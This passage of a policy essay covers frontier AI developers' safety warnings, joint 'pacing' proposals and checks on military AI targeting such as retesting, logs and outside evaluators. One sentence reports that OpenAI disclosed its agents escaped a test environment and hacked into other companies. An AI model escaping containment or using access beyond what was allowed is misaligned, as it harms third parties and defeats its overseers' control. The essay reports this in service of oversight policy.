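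### Developers that warn and sell

Some of the strongest warnings about frontier models come from the companies that build them. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But his company, Anthropic, helps set the pace that those institutions can't match. It told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and then released more capable models.

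A model can be good enough to summarise reports and still be unfit to choose targets, so this is not a contradiction. It is harder to explain why a company that fears the technology should keep advancing it. Amodei answers that other companies would continue without Anthropic, so what matters is how companies build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei also worries that authoritarian governments could build stronger models than the United States does.

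Critics can reply that every developer could make the same argument, and that together they would produce the race they all say they fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but one that slowed alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so each keeps going whatever it expects the others to do. Companies also earn revenue from stronger models, which makes them poor judges of whether the world needs their next one.

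The Pentagon dispute offers some support to both sides. Claude's quality gave Anthropic bargaining power, but Anthropic could not keep frontier AI out of autonomous weapons because OpenAI was ready to sign a looser contract. Staying at the frontier seems to get a company into the negotiations without letting it decide the outcome.

Since no company wants to slow down alone, employees and executives proposed ways to do it together. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More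 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as having the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes binding law. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules in its own interest. The politics may soon change, because Democrats take control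 of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would be an especially poor guide for an army, because a model can predict text very well and still mistake a grain truck for a launcher.

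| Proposal | What it would control | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The speed of automated AI development | No |
| Amodei's plan | How companies train, test and use their strongest models | Only by affecting which models exist |
| OpenAI's limits | How capable a model may become | Only by affecting which models exist |
| February letter from Google and OpenAI staff | Mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Yes, but it would not slow development |

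The February letter eventually gathered nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. It is the only one of the four that concerns how armies use AI. The other three are proposals about the pace of AI development, so a government could adopt them all and still let a commander approve sixty targets in an hour.

Withholding a model from release does not resolve the safety concerns either. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders expect to fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, though Anthropic told her that this would not make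 a model safe. Her sources are anonymous, and both companies have an interest in appearing to have extraordinary technology, but the number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss.

The government may be able to use a model that the public cannot. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April, the month Anthropic revealed the model without releasing it. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts at a model's public release, so it does not require the department to obtain unreleased models. But the public strategy does not forbid the department from obtaining them, and outside researchers would have had little chance to find such a model's flaws first.

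### Checks that could keep up

President Trump has already ordered an annual review of Directive 3000.09. The rules should not depend on a yearly review, which can't assess every model, but it can check whether the duties still cover the ways armies use AI. It would be more useful if the Pentagon published the results. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public report from the UK Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI, is a modest precedent and includes a section on progress since the previous year. A similar Pentagon report could state how many oversight posts are filled, and it would be harder to ignore than an audit every few years.

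Testing has to happen much more often. The directive already requires services to retest weapons after changes, and the Pentagon could extend that duty to software that ranks targets. Suppose the old model gets 30 of 3,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 24 wrong. The new version makes fewer errors, but if the two share only ten, the other 14 are new to its users. Testers should show those 14 cases to the staff before they switch versions. They should also keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, so that developers cannot train a model on the test. If the new version fails, the brigade keeps the old one.

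Armies should also measure the people who review a model's recommendations. The time spent on each target is easy to record, but the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, can mislead. If an AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors, they reject 20 targets and let 80 errors through. If a better AI is wrong about only 20 of 1,000 and reviewers catch every error, they also reject 20. The override rate is 2 percent in both cases, assuming reviewers never reject a good target. Commanders can distinguish the two cases only through exercises that contain known errors. They should not set quotas for time or rejections, because a reviewer can, for example, meet a time quota by leaving a file open without reading it.

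Logs would let investigators reconstruct what happened. For each recommendation, the software should record the model's version, the evidence it used, its ranking, who approved or rejected it, and how long that decision took. Without the version, a brigade that replaces its model every two months may be unable to reproduce a fatal mistake. The logs would have to stay classified because they would be very useful to an enemy, but inspectors from outside the chain of command could still read them.

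Incident reports are most useful when many units use the same model, because one brigade's report of a misidentified truck could protect all the others within hours. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository for such reports. Commanders would have to not assume that a unit with twelve reported near misses is worse than a unit with none, since the second may not be reporting them. They would also have to tell the developer enough to fix the model's flaw, which is difficult when the details are secret.

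Embedded evaluators could look for flaws before a model reaches any army. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements improve on a review based only on a company's own report. But the evaluators work inside the developers, which often cannot see what military users do on classified networks. The Pentagon would need its own independent evaluators to check how a brigade uses the model and whether the brigade's staff catch its errors.

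Tests, logs and evaluators will accomplish little if nobody has the authority to act on the findings. Michael's board can remove barriers, and the Pentagon could give an official outside his organisation the authority to impose one. The head of its operational testing office, for example, could withhold a new model from targeting staff for up to 14 days, or longer with written reasons. The deputy secretary could overrule the delay in writing. A brigade could then get an update the same day if the enemy had found a flaw in the old model, and the written order would show who had decided to skip the test.
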